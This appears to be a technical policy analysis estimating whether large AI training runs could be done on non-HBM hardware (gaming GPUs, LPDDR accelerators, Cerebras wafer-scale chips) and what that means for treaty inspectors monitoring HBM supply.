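At 50 percent utilization, a training run of 10^24 FLOP in 100 days would take about 1,100 RTX 5090s. Together they would have 35 TB of memory, about twice what a trillion-parameter model needs at 16 bytes per parameter. But because each card has less memory than an H100, each copy of the model would be spread over 500 cards instead of 200. Those cards would have to exchange data at every step, which would put a heavier load on the links between them.

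The gaming card's weakest feature is its connection to other cards. H100s in the same server communicate over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips. RTX 5090s have only PCIe, the slot connection found in any PC, with a seventh of the bandwidth. Nvidia's driver (the software that controls the card) also blocks gaming cards from sending data directly to each other, so the data has to go through the server's main memory. Luo and colleagues removed this block with a modified driver, which let eight cards add up their results and share the total at 27.34 GB per second, up from 14.75.

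The RTX 5090's link provides 0.61 GB/s per TFLOP/s of arithmetic, compared with 0.91 for the H100, so the gap is smaller than in link speed alone. The RTX PRO 6000 has the same link and a faster processor, so it gets only 0.25. Each copy of a large model would need only a third as many PRO 6000s as 5090s, but each card would spend more of its time waiting for the others.

Power use is a clearer disadvantage. The RTX 5090 uses almost four times as much electricity per TFLOP/s as the H100, and the RTX PRO 6000 uses 1.7 times as much. Excluding cooling and the rest of the servers, the 1,100 RTX 5090s would draw about 640 kilowatts, while the 234 H100s that could do the same job would draw about 160 kilowatts.

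Using more cards also means more breakdowns. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) estimate in *MEPipe* that a thousand RTX 4090s, the previous generation of gaming card, would lose less than 5 percent of their time to failures. They base this on a report that a cluster of a thousand A100s fails about every 12 hours, and on a training program's ability to recover within a few minutes. The estimate assumes that gaming cards are about as reliable as A100s, but even if they failed five times as often and each recovery took five minutes, the loss would be only 3 to 4 percent.

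The larger run is much harder. It would take about 1.1 million RTX 5090s, and at the A100's failure rate one would fail every 39 seconds, so training would have to continue as cards dropped out. But one of the 234,000 H100s would also fail every three minutes, so developers with large HBM clusters already need ways to handle failures.

### Published training runs

Gaming cards did badly in early tests. *Dissecting the Runtime Performance of the Training, Fine-tuning, and Inference* (2023) tested Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model family, on servers with RTX 3090s and 4090s and on servers with A800s, a version of the A100 for the Chinese market. Some ways of training the 7-billion-parameter model ran out of memory on the gaming cards. Where the gaming cards could train it, the A800s were more than 50 times as fast, except with quantization (storing numbers in fewer bits), which brought the gaming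 cards up to half the A800's speed. The chips can't explain a 50-fold gap, because an A100 has less than twice the 16-bit speed of an RTX 4090 and about twice the memory bandwidth. Most of the gap must have come from software that handled small memories badly.

Better software has since closed most of it. Sun and colleagues' program, MEPipe, cuts each training text into slices and starts the backward pass as early as possible, so that a card doesn't have to keep the activations of many whole texts at once. With four slices per text, the activations take up over 70 percent less memory at their peak. The researchers timed 64 RTX 4090s running MEPipe against 32 A100s on three sizes of Llama model:

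| Model | 64 RTX 4090s, time per step | 32 A100s, time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 3.17 s | 3.22 s |
| Llama 13B | 5.85 s | 6.13 s |
| Llama 34B | 17.04 s | 16.17 s |

Two gaming cards were about as fast as one A100. Sun and colleagues report 35 percent utilization for the gaming cards on the 13B model, but they divide by 330 TFLOP/s, which the RTX 4090 reaches only with a 16-bit running total. They kept the total in 32 bits, which halves the card's peak to 165 TFLOP/s. By that measure, the gaming cards ran at 70 percent of peak and the A100s at 71 percent. The roofline rule predicts this similarity because the two kinds of chip have almost the same bandwidth per FLOP. However, these were speed tests of 100 steps, and the team didn't train any of the models to completion.

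Schultheis and Alistarh worked with a single workstation. Four RTX 4090s trained a 32-billion-parameter model at 3,400 tokens per second and 51 percent utilization. That utilization is respectable, but a run of 10^24 FLOP would take about 49 years at that speed. Four L40S cards, which Nvidia makes for data centers and which also use GDDR, reached 4,200 tokens per second at only 29 percent utilization. The researchers think the L40S cards slowed down to avoid overheating or drawing too much power.

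Fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) gives similar results. *Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with RoundPipe* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026), also from Tsinghua University, describes a program that keeps the model in the server's main memory and sends each group of layers to whichever GPU is free. On eight RTX 4090s, RoundPipe reached at least 76 percent of the speed of existing programs on eight A800s. This comparison favors the gaming cards, because on the A800s RoundPipe ran up to 1.47 times as fast as those programs.

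The largest published pretraining run on gaming cards appears to be the one that produced Puro-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model. The team, also at Tsinghua, trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens, using 24 RTX 5090s for about 10 days and 96 for another 7. They chose these cards partly because policy and cost kept them from getting Nvidia's Blackwell data-center chips. The model performed nearly as well as Qwen2.5-1.5B, an older Alibaba model of similar size. Multiplying the cards' measured speed by their running time gives about 1.7×10^22 FLOP, a sixtieth of the smaller reference run. Nobody has published a run on GDDR cards anywhere near frontier scale.

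The 24 cards averaged 238 TFLOP/s each, or 73 percent of peak, doing most of the arithmetic in 8 bits. With 96 cards the average fell to 192 TFLOP/s, or 59 percent. Each step still processed 1,536 texts, so each card had a quarter as much to compute before sharing results with the others. A larger model and larger batches would give each card more work per step, so utilization needn't keep falling at this rate on 1,100 cards. DeepSeek reached about 44 percent on 2,048 H800s, though with a far larger model.

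Luo and colleagues, who put the cost of the Puro-2B run at $6,900, calculate that an RTX 5090 gives 2.7 times as much computing per dollar as an H200. The comparison is not quite like for like, because their RTX 5090 price of $0.31 per hour is what they pay to own and power the cards over five years, while their H200 price is a market rent that includes the provider's profit. The RTX 5090's launch price understates the full cost of using the cards. Eight cards at $1,999 each come to $16,000, but at the monthly cost Luo and colleagues report, an eight-card server comes to about $106,000 over five years.

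A run of 10^24 FLOP on gaming cards therefore looks feasible, since it needs about 11 times as many cards as the Puro-2B run and programmers have already reduced the known problems. There is no evidence on whether a run of 10^27 FLOP is feasible, because the companies with enough money to try it have HBM chips and no reason to use gaming cards.

### GDDR in data centers

Nvidia's *RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition* (2025) describes a data-center card with 96 GB of GDDR7. Its bandwidth is 1.6 TB/s, slightly less than the workstation version's. The card has about 3.2 bytes of bandwidth per 1,000 FLOP, close to the H100's 3.4. An inspector who found a hall full of these cards would have found a real AI cluster, even though it contained no HBM.

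Nvidia has also turned to GDDR to get around limits on HBM. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), Nvidia announced two chips for China in late 2023, the L20 and L2, based on the same processors as its gaming cards. After the US restricted the H20 in 2025, Nvidia said it would develop a new chip for China, the B30, with GDDR7 instead of HBM. It also designed the RTX Pro 6000D for China, but by September 2025 China had effectively blacklisted the card. China was reportedly pressing the US to relax its controls on HBM at about the same time, so the rejection is only weak evidence that the card was bad at AI work.

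In 2025 Nvidia announced a more ambitious design, Rubin CPX, a chip with 128 GB of GDDR7 for reading long prompts. According to *Rubin CPX*, an online reference page, it would have done 30,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, which is 20 percent more than the HBM version of Rubin and about nine times as many as an RTX 5090. Nvidia chose GDDR because reading prompts depends mainly on arithmetic, as pretraining does. A government designing its own chip around GDDR therefore wouldn't have to accept the slow arithmetic of Nvidia's gaming cards.

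Nvidia dropped the Rubin CPX before selling any. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia removes Rubin CPX accelerators from its roadmap* (2026) noted that the chip was missing from the company's March 2026 presentation, which featured chips with large on-chip SRAM instead. Ian Buck, an Nvidia vice president, told reporters that the company had pulled CPX to concentrate on faster text generation. He said that it was "still a good idea" that Nvidia would reconsider for its next generation, and that existing GPUs could read prompts well enough for now. That sounds like a decision about priorities, and a similar chip could still go on sale within a few years.

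### Licenses, cooling and error correction

Nvidia's license is the obstacle companies worry about most. Under Nvidia's driver agreement, software for GeForce cards, its gaming line, "is not licensed for datacenter deployment". The agreement also forbids users to bypass technical limits in the software or modify the parts that Nvidia doesn't publish as source code. A company that breaks these terms automatically loses its license, has to destroy its copies of the software and may end up in arbitration in California. It would also risk its relationship with its main supplier. Luo and colleagues, who trained Puro-2B, blame the terms for the lack of a public rental market in RTX 5090s, and say the terms are why they didn't publish the details of one of their driver changes. But a government that is already breaking a treaty would hardly care about a software license, and the restriction on gaming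 cards doesn't apply to the RTX PRO 6000.

Money can solve the cooling and size problems of gaming cards. The RTX 5090 has its own fans and a thick cooler meant for a desktop PC, whereas the server version of the RTX PRO 6000 relies on strong airflow through the case, as Puget Systems' *NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Workstation Edition 96GB* explains. The Puro-2B team fitted eight RTX 5090s into each server, and those eight cards alone give off up to 4.6 kilowatts of heat. A company renting space in an ordinary data center might struggle to find a site that accepts such servers, but a state can put up its own building.

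Error correction matters because an electrical fault can change a bit in memory and corrupt the model unnoticed. Nvidia lists error-correcting memory for all three versions of the RTX PRO 6000 (server, workstation and lower-power workstation). A project using gaming cards could save copies of the model regularly and go back to an earlier one whenever the training error jumped. This would waste some computing time, but it wouldn't stop a state or, probably, a determined company.

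Gaming cards may cause more trouble for inspectors than for the people training AI on them. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out older and general-purpose chips, which lack built-in security, and this is partly why they expect inspectors to be able to monitor chips in declared data centers. The server version of the RTX PRO 6000 has secure boot, which checks the card's software at startup, and inspectors might be able to build on that. For cards with nothing similar, inspectors would have to rely on outside measurements, such as the power a server draws and the data it sends over the network.

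## Judging accelerators built on LPDDR memory

Gaming cards have fast memory but little of it. Accelerators built on LPDDR have far more memory than an H100 but usually less bandwidth. Phone makers buy LPDDR in enormous volumes, which keeps it cheap. It comes in ordinary packages that sit on a standard circuit board, so a chipmaker needs no interposer. Each package has low bandwidth, so designers attach dozens of them to a processor to raise the total.

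LPDDR also saves power. In *LPDDR6 Memory*, Ferro (2026) cites Micron tests in which LPDDR5X, the generation before LPDDR6, used over 75 percent less power than the DDR5 memory in ordinary servers. Frank Ferro markets memory designs for Cadence, an American company that sells design software and ready-made circuit designs to chipmakers.

Companies that can buy HBM still prefer it for training. In Semiconductor Engineering's *The Best DRAMs For Artificial Intelligence*, Steve Roddy of the chip designer Quadric calls HBM's cost and power "a rounding error" next to those of the large processors in training chips. But in the same article, Brett Murdock of Synopsys says that HBM is essentially off-limits to China, so Chinese companies use LPDDR5X in their AI chips and are moving to LPDDR6.

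### Crescent Island and the AI200

Intel presented Crescent Island, a data-center GPU, at the Hot Chips chip-design conference in August 2026. Intel (2026) describes it as "optimized for AI inference". It comes on an air-cooled 350-watt card. Intel's own card will have 160 GB of LPDDR5X, and other manufacturers may build versions with up to 480 GB, according to ServeTheHome's *Intel Crescent Island 160GB to 480GB LPDDR5X AI GPU at Hot Chips* (2026). Intel planned to send samples to customers in the second half of 2026, and TechSpot expects the chip to go on sale in 2027.

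Intel gave no bandwidth figure for Crescent Island at the conference, but TechSpot expects 684 GB/s, a fifth of the H100's. Intel hasn't published a FLOP/s figure either. According to ServeTheHome, the chip has 32 cores, compared with 20 in Intel's previous generation, and its matrix units are 16 stages deep instead of 4, so it should do about 6.4 times as much matrix arithmetic per clock cycle if the units are otherwise alike. Its arithmetic speed is therefore probably high relative to its memory bandwidth.

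Intel defends this balance by comparing Meta's Llama 2 70B with Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K2's weights take up about seven times as much memory, but the chips read about a quarter as many bytes for each token. This is a good argument for favoring capacity over bandwidth in text generation. Training benefits less, because splitting a model into experts lowers its arithmetic intensity.

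In October 2025, Qualcomm announced the AI200, which it calls a "purpose-built rack-level AI inference solution" (Qualcomm, 2025). According to Qualcomm's *AI200*, each card has 768 GB of LPDDR, and a rack of 56 cards has 43 TB, a bandwidth of 414 TB/s and a power limit of 140 kilowatts. The company now lists the AI200 as an active product, but it isn't clear how many racks it has delivered.

The AI200's bandwidth works out at 7.4 TB/s per card, which is more than twice the H100's and surprisingly high for LPDDR. Qualcomm's *Inference‑first architecture built for hyperscale* lists only 0.55 TB/s for the company's earlier card, the Cloud AI 100 Ultra. Even at LPDDR5X's top speed of 10.7 gigabits per second per line, the AI200 would need about 5,500 data lines, compared with 512 for 684 GB/s. A card with that many lines probably carries several processors. The same page lists 38.6 TB of memory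 for the rack instead of 43 TB, so the specifications may not be final. Qualcomm's next card, the AI250, fuses memory dies with computing dies, which makes HBM harder to define.

### The Cadence design and the processor it could feed

The third design is a memory system for AI accelerators that Cadence, which doesn't make AI chips, showed in November 2026. It uses LPDDR6 and provides 3.1 TB/s of bandwidth and 576 GB of capacity (Schilling 2026, *LPDDR6 für KI-Beschleuniger*). Ferro gives the bandwidth of one LPDDR6 device as 691 gigabits per second, or 86 GB/s, so the system would need about 36 devices with 16 GB each.

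The Cadence system's 36 devices provide 93 percent of an H100's memory bandwidth and seven times its capacity. But the H100 dates from 2022, and a single HBM4 stack provides only slightly less bandwidth than the whole Cadence system.

Cadence leaves the processor to its customers. The roofline rule gives the peak speed that the memory could keep busy. The H100 needs about 295 FLOP per byte to reach its own peak, so a processor with the same balance would have

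3.1 TB/s × 295 FLOP per byte ≈ 915 TFLOP/s.

Such a chip would wait for memory about as often as an H100 does, and it would have 93 percent of the H100's peak speed. The result changes with the arithmetic intensity of the work:

| Work | FLOP per byte | Peak speed that 3.1 TB/s keeps busy |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication on 250 tokens, as in one expert | 238 | 738 TFLOP/s |
| Work that just keeps an H100 busy | 295 | 915 TFLOP/s |
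| Matrix multiplication on 2,000 tokens | 1,430 | 4,400 TFLOP/s |

The last figure is too generous for a whole training run, because even an H100 spends part of its time on memory-bound work, and a processor with 4,400 TFLOP/s would spend a much larger share. The middle figure is the safest estimate.

At 915 TFLOP/s and 50 percent utilization, a run of 10^24 FLOP in 100 days would take about 253 chips, compared with 234 H100s. The 253 chips would hold 146 TB of LPDDR6, as much memory as 12,000 phones with 12 GB each. The run of 10^27 FLOP would need as much as 12 million phones, roughly 1 percent of a year's worldwide sales. An inspector would have little chance of noticing either purchase in the memory market, and a treaty limit on LPDDR tight enough to prevent them would also restrict the supply for phones and laptops.

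No company has announced that such a training chip is on the market. Ferro writes that training needs more than 1 TB/s, which makes HBM the primary choice, and he recommends LPDDR and GDDR for inference. But he ends by calling LPDDR6 the best trade-off of cost, capacity and power for both training and inference. The November design has three times his 1 TB/s threshold, so it would meet his condition for training. Design & Reuse wrote in July 2025 that numerous customers were already designing chips with Cadence's LPDDR6 circuits, but it didn't say what the chips were for.

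The table applies the same calculation to all three designs. The AI200's power is its share of the whole rack.

| | Crescent Island | AI200 card | Cadence design | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory type | LPDDR5X | LPDDR5X | LPDDR6 | HBM |
| Capacity (GB) | 160 to 480 | 768 | 576 | 80 |
| Bandwidth (TB/s) | 0.68 (expected) | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.35 |
| 16-bit speed (TFLOP/s) | No published figure | No published figure | Depends on the processor | 989 |
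| Speed the memory keeps busy at 295 FLOP per byte (TFLOP/s) | 200 | 2,200 | 915 | 989 |
| Power (W) | 350 | 2,500 | Depends on the processor | 700 |
| Stated purpose | Inference | Inference | AI accelerators | Training and inference |
| Status, December 2026 | Samples | Listed as active | Design for chipmakers | In wide use |

By this measure, replacing one H100 would take about five Crescent Islands, provided each can do at least 200 TFLOP/s. The smaller run would need about 1,150 cards drawing 400 kilowatts in total. That is about as many cards as with the RTX 5090, but a third less electricity.

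### What makes an inference chip unable to train

All three figures assume that the chip can train at all. Training adds a backward pass and an optimizer step, the update of the parameters, to the forward pass that inference also uses. The backward pass needs no new kind of arithmetic. In the forward pass, a layer multiplies its weights W by the activations X to get Y = WX. On the way back, the chip receives a matrix G, which shows how much each number in Y affected the error, and computes two products:

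- GXᵀ, the gradient for the weights
- WᵀG, which it passes to the layer before

The ᵀ means the matrix has its rows and columns swapped. Each product takes as many FLOP as the forward multiplication. A chip can therefore do the backward pass if it can multiply any two matrices, but not if its weights are fixed in the circuits or must be prepared in advance.

The optimizer step is slightly more demanding, because it reads and rewrites everything the chip stores for each parameter. Even if this data filled the whole memory, the optimizer step would take about 0.5 seconds on a 160 GB Crescent Island, 1.4 seconds on the 480 GB version and 0.2 seconds on an AI200 card. Adding 1.4 seconds would lengthen a training step as long as DeepSeek-V3's by about 7 percent.

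Number formats are a more likely obstacle. Gradients range from large to extremely small, and floating-point numbers can represent both because they store an exponent. Integers are evenly spaced, so a chip that works only with 8-bit integers would round most small gradients to zero. Training doesn't need high precision everywhere, though, as the Puro-2B run showed. If a chip lacks the 32-bit format that the optimizer normally uses, the server's CPU can do the optimizer step.

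Crescent Island doesn't have this problem. It supports formats from 4-bit to 64-bit floating point, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel details long-awaited Crescent Island AI GPU at Computex* (2026). Training software exists too. PyTorch, the most popular toolkit for writing training programs, has supported training on Intel GPUs since version 2.5, and its developers say that moving a program from an Nvidia card mostly means changing the device name. That version covered earlier Intel chips, but Intel is building Crescent Island's software on the same foundations. The *Intel GPU & CPU Enabling Status and Feature Plan* for early 2026 includes faster backward passes for attention. ServeTheHome lists oneCCL, a library that training programs use to add up gradients across chips, among Crescent Island's software.

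A buyer could train on Intel's Crescent Island chip, but slowly, mainly because of its limited memory bandwidth. TechSpot calls the chip "inference-only", but from what Intel has published, that label describes the intended market.

The AI200 is harder to judge. It uses Qualcomm's Hexagon processors, and Tom's Hardware lists 8-bit and 16-bit floating point among the formats of recent versions, which would be enough for the forward and backward passes. Qualcomm hasn't confirmed the AI200's formats. Qualcomm's software kit is for optimizing models that are already trained, so a government would have to write its own training software, including the code that turns each matrix multiplication into instructions for the chip. RATrain's developers did something similar for a Chinese supercomputer processor, so a capable team could probably manage it, but Qualcomm could make the job very slow by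 keeping the low-level instructions secret. NAND Research's *Qualcomm AI200 & AI250* concludes that Qualcomm may have given up the flexibility that lets GPUs handle both training and inference. The published specifications don't show whether any such limit is in the circuits or only in the software.

Both products have weaker links between chips than the H100. Crescent Island uses the same generation of PCIe as the RTX 5090. The AI200 uses the next generation of PCIe inside a rack and Ethernet, the ordinary networking standard, between racks. Their large memories partly make up for this, because a model can be split among fewer chips. One copy of a trillion-parameter model at 16 bytes per parameter would fill 200 H100s, but only 100 Crescent Islands with 160 GB each or 21 AI200 cards (less than half a rack).

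LPDDR's poor protection against errors could also hurt a long training run. John Eble of Rambus, another company that designs memory circuits, told Semiconductor Engineering that LPDDR lacks the error correction of server memory and can't recover when a whole memory chip fails. Intel has added error correction to Crescent Island and a way to stop using damaged areas of memory. LPDDR6 has some error correction built in.

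### Inference chips in reinforcement learning

A chip that can't do a backward pass could still help with reinforcement learning, because a project could generate text on it and update the parameters on another kind of chip.

The AI200's bandwidth makes this a serious possibility. In the earlier example, about 110 H100s took 100 days to do 10^23 FLOP of generation with 32 texts at a time. At the same 32 FLOP per byte, an AI200 card could sustain about 237 TFLOP/s, if it can compute that fast. Forty-nine cards, fewer than the 56 in a single rack, could then do the same work in 100 days. A Crescent Island card would reach only 22 TFLOP/s, so the project would need about 530 of them.

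Intel addresses slow generation with speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks all the guesses at once, using each weight it reads for several tokens instead of one. At Hot Chips, Intel showed large mixture-of-experts models completing 2.9 to 4.9 tokens per check. HotHardware's *Intel Crescent Island GPU Flexes 32 Xe3P Cores, 480GB LPDDR5X* notes that this shifts the bottleneck from memory to arithmetic, which seems to be the chip's strength. H100s can also use speculative decoding, so it would help a Crescent Island cluster without necessarily closing its gap with H100s.

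### Chips that combine HBM and LPDDR

A memory check would still catch the newest chips that use LPDDR alongside HBM. Nvidia's Vera Rubin servers attach up to 1.5 TB of LPDDR5X to the Vera processor, which coordinates the Rubin GPUs. HotHardware's *AMD MI455X Could Combine HBM4 And LPDDR For Massive AI Memory Capacity* explains that the servers keep the key-value cache there and copy it to the GPUs' HBM when needed. HotHardware also argues, based on a promotional video, that AMD's MI455X has LPDDR next to the GPU itself, but acknowledges that this is mostly speculation. ServeTheHome describes an Intel concept for a future chip with HBM5 and LPDDR.

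In all of these, LPDDR stores some of the data that HBM would otherwise hold, and HBM handles the data that needs high bandwidth. The same division would suit training, with the optimizer state in LPDDR. That would free up to two thirds of the HBM, but designers also need the stacks for their bandwidth, so they wouldn't cut the number of stacks by that much. Any cut would still raise the computing power per stack, so an inspector who estimates a country's FLOP/s from its number of HBM stacks would underestimate it.

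Electronic Design's *AMD Moves from HBM to LPDDR5X with New Memory-on-Package SoC* (2026) reported in July that AMD was replacing "hard-to-find" HBM with LPDDR5X in its latest Versal processor. Versal is a programmable chip for uses such as communications and robotics, so the change is weak evidence about large training runs. But it shows that an HBM shortage can push a chipmaker to redesign a product around LPDDR, even without a treaty.

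## Judging wafer-scale chips and other designs that rely on on-chip SRAM

SRAM makes it easy for a chip designer to get high bandwidth but hard to get enough capacity, the opposite of LPDDR. A few companies build processors that keep all their working data in on-chip SRAM and use no HBM. The largest of these processors is made by the American company Cerebras, whose customers have already used its machines for a training run of nearly 10^24 FLOP.

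### What SRAM costs in area

SRAM takes up more silicon than DRAM because it usually stores each bit in six transistors, while DRAM needs one transistor and one capacitor. Cerebras makes a whole wafer into one processor instead of cutting it into dies, and its current design, the WSE-3, has 44 GB of SRAM on 46,225 mm² of silicon. Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026), in the SemiAnalysis report *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please*, write that SRAM takes up half of that area. That comes to about 525 mm² per gigabyte, nearly two thirds of the area of an H100's die. At that density, matching the H100's 80 GB of HBM would take 42,000 mm², almost the whole wafer. A simpler layout could be denser, since Cerebras splits its SRAM among 900,000 small cores, but a single HBM3E stack holds 36 GB on little more than a square centimeter.

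In return, the WSE-3 has 21 petabytes per second (21,000 TB/s) of memory bandwidth, about 6,000 times as much as an H100. Its roofline corner is at 0.74 FLOP per byte, compared with 295 for the H100, so memory bandwidth almost never limits it.

SRAM has also nearly stopped shrinking. Cerebras's first wafer, on TSMC's 16-nanometer process, had 18 GB of SRAM. The next one, at 7 nanometers, had 40 GB, but moving to 5 nanometers added only 4 GB, although the number of logic transistors grew by about half. Xie and colleagues report that SRAM cells on the most common 3-nanometer process are no smaller than at 5 nanometers, and they expect little improvement after that. Cerebras can't make the chip bigger either, because it already uses the whole wafer. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) report, any extra SRAM would have to replace arithmetic units.

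A country that has only older chip factories could still make SRAM chips with almost as much memory as the newest ones, though their arithmetic would be slower.

### Cerebras's current machines

In August 2026 Cerebras announced the WSE-3 Turbo, the same 5-nanometer wafer as the WSE-3 running at twice the clock speed. ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Intros Faster WSE-3 Turbo Processor and First Rack-Scale CS-4 System* (2026) lists its specifications, and Gwennap's *Cerebras Dives Into WSE Architecture* gives the speed and power of the older WSE-2.

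| | WSE-2 | WSE-3 | WSE-3 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | CS-2 | CS-3 | CS-4 (three wafers) |
| TSMC process | 7 nm | 5 nm | 5 nm |
| SRAM (GB) | 40 | 44 | 44 |
| SRAM bandwidth (PB/s) | 20 | 21 | 43 |
| 16-bit speed (PFLOP/s) | 7.5 | 15.6 | 31 |
| H100-equivalents | 7.6 | 15.8 | 32 |
| Link to the outside (GB/s) | No published figure | 150 | 300 |
| Power per wafer (kW) | Up to 23 | 25 | About 43 |

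Cerebras advertises 125 PFLOP/s for the WSE-3, eight times the figure in the table. The advertised number is for sparse arithmetic, in which the chip skips multiplications by zero, and applies only if seven out of eight can be skipped. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* notes that Cerebras has disclosed no figure for ordinary, dense arithmetic, so the table uses Xie and colleagues' estimate. The draft treaty requires a declaration at 16 H100-equivalents. A single WSE-3 counts as 15.8 by the dense figure, just under the threshold, and 126 by the advertised one.

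Xie and colleagues estimate that the parts for a CS-3 and its companion server cost about $450,000. In *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4*, Xie, Shan and Chu (2026) estimate that 40 systems cost over $20 million, or at least $500,000 each, and they expect the CS-4 to cost about the same per wafer. At $500,000, a CS-3 costs about $32,000 per H100-equivalent, close to the price of an H100.

Cerebras uses much more logic silicon for the same performance, however. TSMC can fit about sixty H100 dies on one wafer, which together do about 59 PFLOP/s, almost four times as much as a WSE-3 and twice as much as a Turbo. But the H100 dies also need HBM and an interposer. Cerebras (2026) told investors in August that it uses no HBM, no CoWoS (TSMC's method of packaging processors with HBM) and no 3-nanometer production, all of which are in short supply. An inspector watching only HBM factories and CoWoS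 lines would therefore miss these machines.

Another country would find the design hard to copy. Every wafer has defects, so TSMC makes special masks for each batch to route the wiring around them. Cerebras also had to develop its own power supply, cooling plate and connector, because an ordinary package would crack as a slab of silicon 21.5 centimeters wide heated up. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, Cerebras (2026) describes its processor as the only wafer-scale one ever sold commercially.

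Cerebras may add stacked memory to its wafer-scale design. ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Talks Going Rack-Scale with Their WSEs at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that the CS-5 is due in 2027 and that its successor, the CS-6, will have DRAM stacked on top of the wafer.

### How weight streaming works

A trillion-parameter model with 16 TB of training data in memory would fill the SRAM of 364 wafers. Cerebras avoids this with a method it calls weight streaming, which keeps the model outside the wafer. *Benchmarking the Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) and *Jais 2* (2026), a report on an Arabic-English model, describe the procedure:

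1. A separate memory system called MemoryX stores all the weights, gradients and optimizer state.
2. Each wafer loads a different part of the text batch into its SRAM.
3. MemoryX sends out the weights of the model's first layer, and a network called SwarmX copies them to every wafer.
4. Each wafer multiplies the weights by its own activations and keeps the results. The next layer's weights follow, until the forward pass is complete.
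5. In the backward pass, the wafers work through the layers in reverse and send out the gradients for each one. SwarmX adds up the gradients from all the wafers on the way.
6. MemoryX uses the totals to update the weights, and the next step begins.

The wafers never need room for the whole model, and adding more wafers doesn't require splitting the model among them. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* lists a limit of 1.2 petabytes of outside memory for the CS-3, enough for 24 trillion parameters.

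Weight streaming avoids HBM but still needs a small amount of ordinary DRAM. Each CS-3 already comes with a server holding 6 TB of DDR5, meant for key-value caches, and three of these servers could store the 16 TB. No treaty could usefully track DRAM purchases that small.

Xie and colleagues call the link into the wafer the weakest part of the design and explain why Cerebras can't easily improve it. TSMC prints the same pattern 84 times across the wafer, so adding link circuits at the edge would mean adding them in the middle too, where they would be useless.

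A simple calculation shows when the link slows training down. A WSE-3 can do about 104,000 FLOP in the time it takes to receive one byte. Each weight takes 2 bytes and has to arrive twice, once for the forward pass and once for the backward pass. For every token, training does about 6 FLOP per weight, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. To stay busy, the wafer must therefore process about

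104,000 × 4 ÷ 6 ≈ 69,000 tokens

each time it receives the weights. This number doesn't depend on the size of the model, as long as the model uses all its weights for every token.

The activations of those tokens have to fit in SRAM. For a model with 70 billion parameters, like the larger Jais 2, storing what passes between the layers takes almost 1 MB per token. The wafer's 44 GB therefore holds about 45,000 tokens, which would keep it busy about two thirds of the time at best. Recomputing some activations would let it hold more tokens.

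Mixture-of-experts models are much harder to train with weight streaming. DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, but a large batch uses all of them, so the wafer would have to process 1.3 million tokens per delivery of weights to stay busy. It has room for only about 45,000, so it would be busy less than 4 percent of the time. Most leading open models now use mixture-of-experts designs, so weight streaming suits them poorly unless developers change the method.

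Xie and colleagues say that streaming weights on and off the wafer is impossible at this link speed, but they are writing about text generation, which does far less computation with the weights each time they are loaded. For generation, Cerebras keeps the weights in SRAM, spreads the layers over many wafers and sends only the activations from one wafer to the next.

### What customers have trained on Cerebras systems

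The early models are now mostly of historical interest. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) describes a family of models with up to 13 billion parameters, which Cerebras trained on Andromeda, a cluster of CS-2 systems. Cerebras also checked that the cluster could run training steps on a model larger than GPT-3 with no software changes beyond the model's settings. *Jais and Jais-chat* (2023) reports training the first Jais model on 16 CS-2s.

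Jais 2, from 2026, is much stronger evidence. Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi built it with Cerebras and a company called Inception. They trained the 70-billion-parameter version from scratch on about 2.2 trillion tokens, using up to 64 CS-2 systems. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that comes to

6 × 70 billion × 2.2 trillion ≈ 9×10^23 FLOP,

which is just below the level at which the draft treaty would ban training. The report doesn't say how long the run took. At 50 percent utilization, 64 systems would have needed about 45 days. The model did well on Arabic tests and reasonably well in English, so this was a real training run and not a speed test.

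*Jais 2* reports that 64 systems were nearly 64 times as fast as one. This shows that the wafers didn't slow each other down, but not how much of the time each one was busy. The CS-2 was probably well suited to a model of this size. Its SRAM had room for about 41,000 tokens per delivery, and if its link was as fast as the CS-3's, it needed only about 33,000 to stay busy, because its arithmetic was slower.

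The developers ran the last stage of reinforcement learning on A100s and H100s, which use HBM. A project without HBM would have had to run this stage another way, though the developers may have chosen GPUs because the software was more convenient.

Cerebras says in its prospectus that many customers have trained models more than ten times as fast as on leading GPU systems of the same generation. This is hard to interpret without knowing how large the GPU systems were, since one WSE-3 does as much arithmetic as 16 H100s.

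Cerebras still offers training through its Training Cloud, which SiliconANGLE (2026) described in April as one of its two cloud services. But large customers now come to Cerebras mainly for inference. OpenAI has agreed to deploy 750 megawatts of Cerebras systems by 2028 and already runs its GPT-5.6 Sol model on them. Amazon's cloud business is also adopting them for inference. Wheatley's *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock* (2026) reported a deal with Microsoft in November. Hardware sales fell to $69 million in the third quarter of 2026, from $97 million a year earlier, while revenue from cloud and other services more than tripled to $142 million (24/7 Wall St., *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026*, 2026).

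The OpenAI deal alone could supply more computing power without HBM than the larger reference run needs. If a third of the 750 megawatts went to cooling and other equipment, the rest could run about 20,000 WSE-3s, equivalent to 316,000 H100s. The run needs 234,000.

### Small SRAM chips

Nvidia now sells an SRAM chip too. It got the design in December 2025 through a $20 billion deal with the start-up Groq, and presented the resulting system, the Groq 3 LPX, at Hot Chips in August 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's report on the talk, *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), each chip has about 500 MB of SRAM and no HBM. A rack of 256 chips has 128 GB of SRAM, 40 PB/s of bandwidth and 315 PFLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic. Each chip therefore has about 60 percent of an H100's 8-bit speed and nearly 50 times its memory bandwidth.

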